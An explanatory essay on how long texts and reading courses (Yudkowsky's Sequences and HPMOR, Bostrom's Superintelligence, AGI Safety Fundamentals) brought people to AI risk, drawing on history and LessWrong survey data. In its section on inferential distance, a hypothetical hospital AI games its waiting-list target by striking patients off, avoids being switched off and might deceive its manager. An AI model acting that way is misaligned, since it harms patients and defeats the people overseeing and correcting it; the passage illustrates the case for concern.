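# Long texts and reading courses as a way into AI risk

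## Which texts and courses served as the way in?

For about two decades, people who think advanced AI could destroy humanity have relied on long texts to introduce newcomers to the subject. Around 2010, they might have sent a newcomer a link to several hundred blog essays on clear thinking, or to a Harry Potter fan novel that would eventually reach 122 chapters. After 2014 they could recommend an academic book by an Oxford philosopher, and from 2021 a reading course in which small groups read set papers and discuss them every week. Much of this reading is not about AI. The people who recommended it expected philosophy, psychology and fiction to lead readers to the subject.

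AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable, lasting catastrophe. The argument for it starts from humans' position among the animals, which they owe to their brains rather than their muscles. The Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the example of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. A machine that surpassed people in general intelligence could have the same power over them. It could be dangerous without hating anyone, because its makers might fail to specify the goal they wanted, or training might instil a different one, and almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources. Humans have the advantage of making the first move, since they build the machine, and AI safety is the research and policy work meant to make good use of that advantage.

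### The institute, the forum and the movement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, the institute's first stated mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. It changed that mission in 2007, and over its first decade it shifted its focus from building a friendly AI towards reducing the danger from an unfriendly one. It took its present name in 2013.

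In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started a blog called Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky began posting there almost immediately. His posts became the initial material for LessWrong, a web forum that opened in 2009 and described itself as a community blog for refining "the art of human rationality". Rationality here means fitting one's beliefs to the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. The people and organisations that formed around the forum make up the rationalist community. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction, and Scott Alexander, another regular contributor, left to start his own blog. By 2015, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017, and according to the same entry, activity has since recovered and remained steady.

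Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement with many of the same members. Its adherents look for the most effective ways to do good, and some of them concluded that reducing AI risk was one. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the strengthening of ties between the two groups to 2013. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to EA, made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and gave $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI the following year. This funding meant that people convinced by the essays in 2017 could look for a job or a grant, when in 2009 there had been hardly anywhere to apply for a job.

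### The texts

The Sequences are the essays that Yudkowsky wrote for the two blogs between 2006 and 2009. For years they had no fixed boundary or order. Rob Bensinger, who edited them into a book, compared the old arrangement to a looping web, and readers had complained to him that they did not know where to start. The book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, came out as an e-book on 12 March 2015. MIRI's announcement, *Rationality* (2015), lists around 340 posts in six volumes. Bensinger's post *Rationality* (2015) lists 333 blog essays and five older pieces from Yudkowsky's website, in 26 groups lettered A to Z. One commenter on that post put the total at about 600,000 words, which another compared to *War and Peace*. The Apple edition of Yudkowsky's *Rationality* (2015) has 1,775 pages. The book is still only a selection, and a LessWrong user who defined the Sequences more broadly counted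 702 posts and 917,854 words.

Very little of the book's outline concerns AI. The first two volumes use the mathematics of probability to explain what it means to hold a belief for good reasons, and describe how people avoid changing their minds. The later volumes cover minds and goals, science and the physical world, human values, and finally Yudkowsky's philosophical mistakes and what he learned from them. One of the 26 groups deals with quantum physics and another with the meanings of words, but none mentions AI in its title. The volumes on goals and on values come closest to AI risk, because the argument for that risk depends on what a machine would want and whether people could say what they want from it.

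Yudkowsky could have sent people to a more direct text, his chapter on AI as a global risk in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. But he believed that too many unfamiliar steps of argument separated what most listeners accepted from the claim about AI. He called this gap inferential distance, and the Sequences supplied the steps.

LessWrong treated the Sequences as required reading. The site still calls them its foundational texts, and *Introduction to the Sequence Reruns*, a post that launched a scheme for rereading them together, says that new members are encouraged to read them but many never get round to it. Advocates have since tried to make the task look smaller. The EA Forum post *Read The Sequences* points out that there are slightly fewer essays than days in the year. The average essay is about 1,800 words long, so reading one a day takes about seven minutes. LessWrong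 also offers a selection of 50 essays, which it estimates takes eight hours to read, in six parts whose descriptions don't mention AI.

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a free online novel that Yudkowsky published in instalments from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. It ended two days after the Sequences came out as a book, and MIRI timed the two to coincide. It has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words, and is longer than the collected essays. In the original books, Harry grows up with an aunt and uncle who dislike him. In this version, his aunt has married an Oxford professor, who has taught him science at home. LessWrong's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* describes a hero with roughly the reasoning skill of Yudkowsky at eighteen, "massively flawed but still pretty darned impressive". The premise does not involve AI. Harry runs experiments on magic,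 and the reader picks up a fair amount of cognitive science and scientific method along the way.

Unlike the earlier texts, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about AI from beginning to end. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Oxford University Press published the 328-page book in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States that September. The early chapters discuss how machines might come to exceed human intelligence, how quickly that might happen, and whether the first such system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Later chapters cover the goals such a system might have and how people might control it. The book is nonfiction, and readers need no familiarity with LessWrong.

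The reading course AGI Safety Fundamentals began in Cambridge, England. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people can. The researcher Richard Ngo compiled the readings, and the local effective altruism group ran a first trial between January and March 2021. A larger round followed that summer. Ngo's *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) lists the version for early 2022, which has an optional week on machine learning followed by seven weeks of core readings. The first three core weeks cover what AGI is, why its goals might diverge from human ones and how that could end in catastrophe. The next three cover technical research, such as training systems on human feedback or working out what happens inside a neural network, and the last covers governance.

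The reading list shows how far the field had moved from its first texts. It includes one chapter of *Superintelligence* and short pieces by MIRI staff, but no core reading is older than 2012. Ngo's fuller version from later in 2022, the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, lists Yudkowsky's work only as optional reading.

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit set up by the team behind the earlier rounds, then took over the course. Its *Who we are* dates its founding to August 2022. It has since added courses on governance and biosecurity, and its *About us* reports that it had trained more than 10,000 people across all subjects by 2026. It now recommends starting with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour course with two to three hours of reading in each of its five weeks. It also offers a two-hour introduction that people can take alone.

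### What it took to read them

The collected Sequences take 40 hours to read and HPMOR takes 44, at 250 words a minute, a common assumption for adult readers. The figure below for *Superintelligence* is an estimate from its page count, at 350 to 400 words a page, because no word count was available. Ngo gave his own times for each reading in the course.

| Text or course | Dates | Length | Reading time | How much concerns AI |
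|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sequences, as collected in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* | Written 2006–2009, collected 2015 | About 600,000 words | 40 hours | A small part |
| LessWrong's selection from the Sequences | Undated | 50 essays | 8 hours (LessWrong's figure) | Not a stated theme |
| HPMOR | 2010–2015 | Over 660,000 words | 44 hours | None of the premise |
| *Superintelligence* | 2014 | 328 pages | About 8 hours (estimate) | All |
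| AGI Safety Fundamentals, core readings for early 2022 | Course began 2021 | Seven weeks | About 12 hours (Ngo's figures) | All |

Reading the collected Sequences, the novel, Bostrom's book and the course list would take a little over 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Only about 20 of those hours would be spent on texts about AI. Probably few people were asked to read all of them at once, since the texts appeared over fifteen years and their advocates often offered one as a substitute for another. But 20 hours out of 100 is an oddly small share for a field that wanted to warn people about AI.

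These reading times are rough estimates. A commenter in *Who sets the read time estimates*, a discussion on the EA Forum, believes that the site assumes 300 words a minute, and at that speed the estimate for the Sequences falls to 33 hours. Difficult prose takes longer to read. Ngo estimated the time needed to read each piece in depth, and allowed 45 minutes for the chapter from *Superintelligence* in his first list but 25 for the same chapter a year later. His total for the core readings fell too, from about 12 hours to about 11, partly because he had swapped some of them. Courses also take time beyond the reading, since seven discussions of an hour and a half add more than ten hours.

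### Informing, persuading and preparing

There are three ways a text can influence someone who ends up working on AI safety. It can inform them that some people consider AI a threat to human survival. It can persuade them that the threat is real and serious enough to deserve their attention. Or it can prepare them to work on it by teaching them the concepts, the open problems and some of what others have already tried.

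Informing someone about AI risk can take just a minute, with the gorilla comparison or a newspaper headline. Persuading usually takes longer, because a sceptical reader wants objections answered, and *Superintelligence* seems best suited to this purpose. Ngo designed his course partly to persuade, since its first half goes through the arguments for concern, and partly to prepare. However, the course does not aim to teach programming or practical machine learning, and Ngo refers people who want those skills to other courses.

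A reader can be persuaded by the case for AI risk without being prepared to assess it. A participant in the first round of the course commented on Ngo's post that they had previously assumed any superintelligent machine would single-mindedly pursue a goal. Popular introductions, including Yudkowsky's, had seemed to take this for granted. Only a course reading called "Goals and Agency" made the participant see that this assumption, one of the weakest points in the case, needed an argument. Ngo agreed that the question mattered and changed one of that week's readings.

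HPMOR does none of the three jobs directly, at least for AI. If it brought people into AI safety, it did so by making them curious about its author and leading them to LessWrong and the Sequences, where they could learn about AI risk. The Sequences are harder to classify. Yudkowsky meant them as general training in how to think about questions where intuition fails, and whether that prepares someone for AI safety depends on how much of the work consists of such questions. Someone who builds tools for inspecting neural networks may need this training less than someone who has to decide whether a machine smarter than its makers would accept correction.

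The jobs also call for different evidence. To find out what informed people, researchers can survey them about where they first heard of AI risk. The answer may be a friend or a podcast even for someone whom a book later persuaded, so a text can rank low as a first contact and still have mattered a great deal. Asking what most influenced someone's career doesn't separate persuasion from preparation, or show whether the person would have chosen the same career without the text. A text's usefulness also depends on when people read it. When Yudkowsky began to write, hardly anyone outside a small circle had heard of AI risk, so an essay could be useful just by introducing the idea. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and fears about AI reached the general public along with it. A long text given to a newcomer today will seldom be their introduction to the subject.

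## Why did early advocates want newcomers to read so much?

Early advocates gave two main reasons for sending newcomers to long texts. They thought the argument for AI risk had too many unfamiliar steps to explain quickly, and that most people needed better habits of reasoning before they could judge it. Long texts also filter their readers, because only people with patience and a taste for abstract argument are likely to finish them.

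Most of the evidence for this reasoning comes from Yudkowsky. He wrote some of it while working on the Sequences and some of it years later, when he knew how LessWrong had turned out and could have adjusted his account of his aims to match.

### Inferential distance

Yudkowsky described the problem of unfamiliar steps in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, a post from 22 October 2007. He wrote that humans evolved in bands of at most 200 hunter-gatherers, who had no writing and shared almost all their knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was or why they should drink water. Speakers rarely had to explain more than one new idea at a time, and anyone who made a claim without obvious support was probably a liar or a fool. He thought people still talk and listen as if they lived in such a band.

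He illustrates inferential distance with a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this argument strong because physicists know how well simple theories have done since Newton. A listener without that background finds it only mildly interesting and decides the biologist is arrogant, and the biologist decides non-scientists are idiots. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Expecting Short Inferential Distances* attributes the failure to the explainer, who gives only the last step of the argument.

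Yudkowsky advised speakers to start from what the audience already accepts and to support each statement before relying on it. He also warned them not to hint that they were a dozen steps ahead, because the audience would find them condescending. People who later told critics to read the Sequences seem to have forgotten this warning.

His account of prehistory is speculative, and he cites no evidence for it in the post, but the advice doesn't depend on it. Anyone who has taught a class has probably confused a student by skipping a step that seemed too obvious to mention.

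### From following instructions to unwanted goals

Yudkowsky claims that a capable AI could pursue goals nobody wanted. A listener who believes that computers follow instructions might conclude that an AI would be dangerous only if someone told it to be. Getting from that belief to Yudkowsky's claim takes about six steps, which are easier to follow with an example, such as a hospital that asks an AI to shorten its waiting list for surgery.

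1. Instructions can describe a result without saying how to reach it. The hospital asks for a shorter list, and the AI looks for ways to shorten it, including some that its programmers never thought of.
2. Nobody writes out the behaviour of a modern AI line by line. Programmers write a training procedure that adjusts the system until its outputs score well, and they may not know exactly what it has learned.
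3. The score is only a stand-in for what people want. The hospital wants patients to get their operations, but the list also gets shorter if the AI strikes off everyone who misses a phone call.
4. An AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. It may predict correctly that the doctors would be horrified, and still choose whatever shortens the list.
5. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to avoid interference. It can't shorten the list once the doctors have switched it off.
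6. A more capable AI finds more ways to reach its goal and is harder to stop. A weak system with this fault would annoy some patients until a manager noticed, but a much stronger one might deceive the manager.

If an explainer leaves out any of these steps, the listener has a sensible objection. Someone who has never considered that a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too will say that a clever machine would know what the hospital meant. The listener will say that the doctors could turn the machine off if they have never thought about why it might resist.

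But the whole chain fits on a page, so most of the 40 hours of reading would have to go towards making the steps believable. If a reader is 90% confident in each of the six steps, given the ones before it, their confidence in the conclusion is about 53%. With twelve steps, it drops to 28%. Anyone explaining the argument therefore has good reason to spend time on every weak step.

The same arithmetic also gives listeners a reason to distrust long arguments, even ones they can't fault. Yudkowsky told the mathematician John Baez in a 2011 interview that a single error was enough to lead a chain of reasoning about AI to an absurd conclusion. He saw this as a reason to train his readers, but a sceptic could just as well doubt the writer.

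### Why Yudkowsky turned to reasoning

In *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, a post of 12 March 2009, Yudkowsky asked what someone could teach, without ever mentioning religion, that would cause students to lose theirs. He imagined surveying the students five years later and comparing them with a control group. He saw religion as a symptom of poor reasoning in general, and thought the poor reasoning would remain if religion vanished overnight. He estimated that an ordinary undergraduate course could introduce nearly all of the basics of good reasoning, yet some Nobel laureates had evidently never learned them.

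The same strategy could apply to AI, though the post isn't about AI. If people learned to reason well about everything, they might work out for themselves that AI was dangerous. This assumes that good reasoners reach that conclusion, which the critics dispute. The experiment he imagined would be a fair test, but he proposed it only as a thought experiment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky connected teaching rationality to his work on AI in an essay of 29 March 2009, "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes". In the version that MIRI later published as part of the book, he says that some causes need supporters who are a little more rational than usual, and that his institute was an extreme case. "After years of bogging down I threw up my hands," he writes, and he set about creating rationalists. He expected many of them to prefer other causes, such as atheism or legalising marijuana, and he didn't mind.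 He argued that if every such cause taught some general rationality and stopped insisting that it was the most important, each would gain supporters from the others' efforts.

This largely explains why so little of the Sequences is about AI. Yudkowsky wanted material that other causes could use too, and a campaigner for drug reform would have had little use for essays that kept returning to the dangers of AI.

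In *[SEQ RERUN] Rationality*, MinibearRex's LessWrong thread for rereading the essay, a commenter pointed out that someone with a bad project would favour the same arrangement. A truce between causes does protect the weak ones from comparison. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this by suggesting a separate forum for arguing about which cause deserved the most money. Another weakness is that better reasoning helps people pursue their goals but doesn't choose the goals for them, so a very rational reader might still care more about drug reform.

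By the 2011 interview, Yudkowsky was describing the Sequences more openly as a way of finding help. He told Baez that he had spent several years trying and failing to get other people involved in AI before he realised he had to go back and explain the basics. He joked that saving the world through AI research could never compete with a charity for sick kittens unless donors knew about scope insensitivity, people's tendency to care hardly any more about a million victims than about a few. He also said anyone thinking about how to build a good AI can make all the usual mistakes about machines, morality and ideal societies at once. He had written the essays to protect readers from those mistakes, and expected reading them to take at least a month.

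Yudkowsky added that the institute had been growing faster and attracting more interesting people since he began explaining the basics. He was looking back on two years of his own work and had a motive to judge it favorably. The institute was also running an annual conference with about 1,000 attendees, which could account for some of the growth.

The institute was blunter about recruitment in its own documents from that year. In February its staff told Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two "readable, marketable books". They listed "evangelism" among their activities, meaning getting more people interested and preparing to assemble a team that could build a safe AI. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), updated that August, includes recruiting supporters through LessWrong, which then had more than 100,000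 visitors a month. In the plan, the institute called the rationality community a critical source of money and talent, and hoped Yudkowsky's books would reach the technical researchers it needed.

The plan was for Yudkowsky to stop recruiting and go back to research once he had finished the books. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he says he wants to hand over community growth, as far as possible, to the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organisation that teaches reasoning skills.

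When Yudkowsky introduced the collected book in February 2015, he gave yet another account of his purpose. He said he had wanted to help people solve big, difficult problems by teaching a way of thinking that schools neglect, and he did not mention AI. He also listed five large mistakes, the worst of which was failing to realise that the hard part of learning to think well is practice rather than theory. This is awkward for anyone who recommends the Sequences as training, because reading several hundred essays provides a lot of theory but little practice. Yudkowsky still believed that the essays had helped a surprising number of people, although not reliably.

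Some of the length came from Yudkowsky's writing schedule rather than from a judgment that newcomers needed 600,000 words. In *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his website, he recalls that he blogged daily from August 2007 to May 2009 because he suspected that a daily deadline would make him write faster. It worked, and he produced an enormous number of posts, which he calls "heavily interdependent" and suggests reading in order.

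### Length as a filter

Imagine that 1,000 people start a very long book, and 100 of them would make good AI safety researchers. Fifty of those 100 finish it, because they enjoy this kind of thing, but only 50 of the other 900 do. Half of the people who finish would therefore make good researchers, compared with a tenth of those who started. An institute would do much better recruiting from the people who finished than from the general public.

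The filter would work even if the case for AI risk fit on one page and the book improved nobody's reasoning, as long as promising people were more likely to finish. This makes it hard to judge the other two reasons from the quality of the people who turned up. *Read The Sequences* says that lots of people doing valuable work in effective altruism became interested through the Sequences or HPMOR, and that this is for good reason. That may be right, but just as many could have come through a book that taught them nothing.

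There is little sign that the institute made the texts long to filter people. In its 2011 plan, it treated LessWrong as a place to find recruits but didn't say that length would help to choose them. It also planned to look for talent more directly, by seeking researchers at mathematics olympiads and programming contests, and by running a two-week summer programme for students with similar records if its annual fundraising grew by $500,000. Although a contest can identify a gifted mathematician in a day, a long book can show who will spend weeks on a strange subject for no reward. This was probably worth knowing around 2009, when AI safety offered hardly any jobs.

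The drawback of the filter is that it loses the 50 promising people who gave up. Some of them would have had small children or demanding jobs, or would have read English slowly. Others would have been religious and stopped when Yudkowsky ridiculed their beliefs. In 2015 he listed his discourtesy as one of five mistakes he had made.

A long text also filters for agreement. Someone who finds the first 50 essays unconvincing is unlikely to read the next 280, so the people who finish will agree with the author more than the people who started did, even if nobody has changed their mind.

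### Would something shorter have done?

Some people accept the case for AI risk as soon as they hear it. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said he had assumed the public would not support holding AI back, and that he might have been wrong. He had heard reports that ordinary people were more willing to listen to calls for holding it back than the people he had spent years talking to.

This is a problem for the practice of giving everyone the same long book, but less of one for the idea of inferential distance than it seems. The distance depends on the listener, and someone with no firm beliefs about computers may have fewer steps to cover than a programmer who is sure that they only follow instructions. A book has to include every step that any reader might lack, whereas someone explaining in person can ask a few questions and skip the steps the listener doesn't need. A LessWrong post from May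 2025 about briefing more than 70 lawmakers on AI links to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, so people were still using the idea where nobody was going to read 340 posts. The institute had also seen the need for something shorter, and its 2011 plan includes a list of frequently asked questions and a series of videos.

Defenders of long texts can reply that agreeing with a conclusion is different from knowing what to do about it. Someone may accept in a minute that machines could outgrow human control, and then decide that well-meaning people should build such a machine first. The institute set out to build a self-improving AI before it turned to the danger. Effective altruists later expressed a similar worry in their 2017 "fidelity model", an argument for preferring channels that carry ideas intact.

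How convincing this is depends on the newcomer. A voter who wants stricter rules for AI companies probably needs only the short version. A researcher deciding whether a safety technique would still work on a much more capable system needs to know which step of the argument the technique addresses and what happens if that step is wrong.

### Passing on the author's mistakes

A text that conveys its author's ideas intact also conveys his mistakes. This is how the participant in Ngo's course had picked up the assumption of a single-minded machine. The problem can spread well beyond AI, as when one critic on the EA Forum complained of hearing many people cite Yudkowsky's views on animal consciousness as their reason for not being vegan. Readers who spend 40 hours with one author also learn his vocabulary and his standards of argument, and may then use them to judge whether he is right.

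People have disputed how far to trust Yudkowsky. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* is an EA Forum post about how much weight people should give his forecasts. Its author later wrote that a second version would have to defend the post's overall claim more explicitly or drop it.

Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that he tried to give readers the means to catch his errors. Much of the Sequences is about how to notice that one is wrong, and he applied this to himself. Some readers did remain unconvinced. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* named Karnofsky, Baez, Katja Grace and Robin Hanson as highly educated people who had read the Sequences and disagreed with the institute, and urged it to engage with them in public. The commenter may have been guessing how much each had read.

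Karnofsky's objections, at least, had little to do with missing steps. He told the institute in February 2011 that he accepted many of its most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence. But he doubted that it had the right team or approach, and he saw few impressive achievements. He had also noticed that the people best placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored them. The staff replied that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days around San Francisco looking for a good rebuttal, found none and become a donor. Karnofsky said that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind, and he did not ask for more to read.

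Inferential distance can also become an excuse for ignoring critics. In *[link] John Baez interviews Eliezer*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2011 interview, one reader despaired of the comments outsiders had left under it. The reader felt that the issues were too complicated and that replying several times would only look fanatical. The outsiders may well have been confused, but anyone can tell a critic that they haven't read enough, whether or not the critic is right. Naming the step the critic has missed is more useful, because the critic can then accept it or say what is wrong with it. Someone who can only point to the whole of the Sequences may not know where the disagreement lies.

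## How did the Sequences and HPMOR bring readers to AI risk?

People who came to AI risk through Yudkowsky's writing usually started with something that wasn't about AI, such as a chapter of his novel or an essay on bias that a friend had sent them. That led them to LessWrong, where they found the Sequences and other people who took AI risk seriously. Those who wanted more could go to a local meetup, attend a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality or apply to one of MIRI's summer programmes. A few went on to do research, and others gave money.

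Most readers probably stopped partway, and some who continued skipped a step. LessWrong users have answered surveys about themselves since 2009. These surveys are a fair guide to how people found the forum and how much of the Sequences they read. They are much less useful for learning who went on to work on AI, because they sample forum users rather than AI safety researchers.

### From the novel to the forum

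Yudkowsky published HPMOR under the pen name Less Wrong, so readers who looked up the author could easily find the LessWrong forum. He also mentioned the site in his author's notes, which fan-fiction writers attach to their chapters. The notes may have mattered less than people remember. Screwtape, the pseudonymous LessWrong user who has run the site's surveys since 2022, remembered finding the forum through a note that told readers to visit it. When he later checked the novel's page on a fan-fiction site, he found only one or two notes that did so.

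HPMOR's story probably did more to bring readers to AI risk. In his experiments on magic, Harry guesses at a rule, works out what he would see if the rule were false, and then tests it. When something surprises him, he takes it as a sign that one of his beliefs is wrong, which LessWrong users call "noticing confusion". A reader who wants to think like Harry can learn how from the Sequences, which explain the same habits in nonfiction. The same collection includes essays on AI, so someone who came to learn the reasoning will also find the argument about AI.

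This habit seems to have lasted. In the 2024 survey, 53% of respondents felt very comfortable with noticing confusion. Only 21% felt as comfortable with calibration, the skill of being right about 70% of the time when one is 70% confident. These are self-ratings, and many respondents will have picked up the habit from the essays rather than the novel.

HPMOR also reached people who would never have read an economist's blog. Screwtape once dated a woman who had read it because she read a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction, and who had no interest in LessWrong. Nobody knows how many readers were like her, or therefore what share of its readers the novel recruited. Other fiction in the same style has brought far fewer people to LessWrong. When the surveys listed it as a way of finding the site, only about 1% of respondents chose it. Screwtape suspects the difference is due to HPMOR's fame among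 Harry Potter fans or to Yudkowsky's invitations to visit the forum. Because HPMOR was popular with clever teenagers, supporters later gave printed copies to olympiad winners.

### Alex Turner's route

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout and went on to do AI safety research, described his route about a year after it began. He stumbled on HPMOR and then read the Sequences. Next he read more about alignment, the problem of building an AI whose goals match what people want. He also read about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. By then Turner accepted that alignment was a serious problem, but he decided it was "basically The Problem" only after he finished *Superintelligence*.

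A survey that asked people what first introduced them to AI risk and what persuaded them could still miss the Sequences. Turner might answer HPMOR to the first question and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to the second, but he read the Sequences in between and might not have picked up Bostrom's book without them.

At the reading speeds assumed earlier, the novel, the essays and Bostrom's book would have taken him about 92 hours. The reading had persuaded him but hadn't prepared him to do the work. He was in the second year of a doctorate, and he wondered whether it was too late to start learning the mathematics and whether he was too far behind people like Yudkowsky to make a difference. He went ahead because he thought the problem needed more people and that they couldn't all leave it to someone else.

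TurnTrout wrote that his route had taken a lot of time and that recommending it to others might be unrealistic. Scott Alexander had tested several articles about alignment on readers, and they seemed equally effective to TurnTrout. TurnTrout wanted to discuss how to get a friend to take alignment seriously with as little effort as possible. He expected a friend studying computer science or mathematics to be more receptive than a professor, although a professor would have more influence.

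Turner's is only one case, and people who gave up after ten chapters rarely write about it. But his account is more trustworthy than most memories of this kind because he was recalling events from the past year, before he could know how his career would turn out. We can't tell from it whether he needed the novel, since a doctoral student with his interests might have come across *Superintelligence* anyway, perhaps a year or two later.

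### How many people came through the novel

Scott Alexander ran the first LessWrong survey in 2009 and got 166 responses. Responses peaked at 3,083 in 2016, when the organisers also sought out people who had left for other sites. Only 13% of those who answered a question about LessWrong still read it regularly, while 64% regularly read Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2020 responses had fallen to 61. Screwtape then revived the survey, and *2022 Survey Results* covers the first one he ran.

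The newest figures are from 2024. Screwtape closed the 2025 survey in January 2026 and planned to publish an analysis that month, but LessWrong's *Surveys* index, which includes posts up to 15 February 2026, lists no results for it.

| Survey | Responses | Found LessWrong through HPMOR | Found it through Scott Alexander's blog | Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | Had read about three quarters or more |
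|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 186 | 28.8% | 9.0% | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| 2023 | 558 | 28.5% | 16.3% | 38.2% | 48.7% |
| 2024 | 279 | 21.9% | 17.3% | 41.1% | 55.2% |

In all three surveys, more people had found LessWrong through HPMOR than through any other source, even though the novel ended in March 2015. Friends accounted for 11% to 14% of respondents and websites about effective altruism for no more than 5% in 2023 and 2024. Two people in the 2024 survey had come from Common Sense Atheism, a blog by Luke Muehlhauser, who later became MIRI's executive director. The novel's share fell between 2023 and 2024, but with samples this small, the drop is only borderline statistically significant.

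Some of these respondents had joined while Yudkowsky was still publishing chapters, so Screwtape looked separately at recent arrivals to see whether the novel was still bringing people in. In 2023, 21.5% of those who had found the community within the past five years had come through HPMOR. In 2024 he narrowed the group to people who had been there for a year or less. Of those 42 people, 8 had come through HPMOR and 9 through Alexander's blog.

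He called this seriously impressive outreach, but it rests on only eight people. For a random sample of 42, the true share could be from about 10% to 33%. Some of the 42 may not be newcomers. In the same results, only 26 people reported being in the community for a year or less, so the 42 probably include some who left that question blank. The 2023 figure, which is based on about 300 people, is better evidence that the novel kept bringing people in after it ended.

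Many more people have read HPMOR than found the community through it. In a 2016 survey, 62% of those who answered a question about the novel had finished it, and only 5% had never heard of it. That survey covered a wider group than the later ones, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people found the community first and read the novel afterwards. The number of readers therefore greatly overstates how many people the novel recruited.

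The people who fill in these surveys are also unusually committed. More than half of the 2024 respondents had taken an earlier LessWrong survey, and 27% had written a post that appeared on the site's front page. Screwtape didn't believe this was true of LessWrong's users in general. Someone who visits twice a month for the posts about AI is much less likely to answer, and may never have heard of the novel.

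### Do LessWrong users still read the Sequences?

About two in five respondents say they have read nearly all of the Sequences, and roughly half say they have read at least three quarters. Only about one in ten say they have read none. These figures are high for such a long collection, even if some people exaggerate. In 2024, another 5% said they had read only the shorter official selection.

The share of respondents who had read nearly all the essays was about ten percentage points higher in 2022 than in 2016. Screwtape guessed that much of the increase was a selection effect, because fewer people found the later survey and those who did were especially keen on LessWrong. The drop in responses, from 3,083 in 2016 to 186 in 2022, is consistent with this explanation.

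None of this shows what newcomers read. Some heavy readers were fairly recent members, including one 2023 respondent who had read nearly all of the Sequences after about two years. But most or all of them could have been long-time members in 2024, when 111 respondents had read nearly all of the Sequences and 115 had been in the community for more than five years. The published results don't break down reading by time in the community, so they can't show whether the habit is dying out.

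Newcomers need the Sequences less to find out about AI, because much of LessWrong now discusses it directly. Someone who came from HPMOR in 2011 might have read for weeks before reaching the argument about AI, which a newcomer could now find on the front page. In the 2023 survey, the site's staff asked whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become "extremely heavy in AI alignment content" over three years. The median answer was 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. Respondents often mentioned the AI content both when asked for the best thing about the site and when asked for the worst. Posts about AI are easy to avoid, and Screwtape skips most of them himself.

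### Did the reading make people reason better?

The survey data also allow a rough check on whether people who have read the Sequences reason better, as Yudkowsky hoped they would.

Once the outcomes were known, Screwtape gave a Brier score to each of 80 people who had answered a handful of questions in the 2023 survey, such as whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024. The score is the average squared gap between a person's probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25.

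The average score was 0.213 for the whole group and 0.212 for the 35 people who had read nearly all of the Sequences. The best forecaster had read less than a quarter of them, and the worst had read nearly all. Screwtape didn't consider any of the differences reliable, and with so few questions a lucky guess can change a person's score a lot. LessWrong also lists a December 2012 post that associates taking part in the community with less bias, but people who were less biased to begin with may have been more likely to join.

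Even a large improvement in forecasting wouldn't settle the matter, because someone can predict the stock market well over six months and still be bad at judging a long argument about machines that don't exist yet. Still, the result counts against any confident claim that reading the Sequences makes people better forecasters.

Readers mostly remember general advice from the essays. In 2023 Screwtape asked them which lesson they had most internalised and used most often. The most common answers, given by 14 people each, were noticing confusion and making beliefs "pay rent", which means expecting a belief to predict something observable. No answer given more than once was about AI. The question's wording favoured everyday habits, so the essays on AI may also have made an impression. Still, the result resembles the experience of Turner, who read the Sequences before the book that finally persuaded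 him.

### How many went further

Some readers may go no further than reading. In 2024, 35% of respondents had been to at least one LessWrong meetup, and 16% went regularly. Only 18 people, or 7%, had attended a full workshop of three days or more, like those the Center for Applied Rationality ran. Thirty-four people had found a job or an employee through the community, so some of them must have done so without attending a workshop. Another 17 thought the community might have helped. Screwtape didn't ask whether the jobs were related to AI.

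Screwtape's published results don't include a ranking of dangers, so they can't show how many respondents put AI first. In 2024 the median respondent saw a 30% chance of a global catastrophe, which the previous year's survey had defined as one that wipes out more than 90% of humanity by 2100. The question didn't specify a cause. When Screwtape asked whether people considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, 24% said yes, 29% said "sorta" and 47% said no. About 15% worked or studied in AI, a category that covers both safety researchers and programmers at advertising companies.

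Donations are harder to measure. Respondents to the 2016 survey reported giving MIRI roughly $130,000 in total, though the person who analysed the responses warned that a single troll could have ruined the figures. A few large donors can also account for most of a total like this, so it may not reflect what the typical reader gave.

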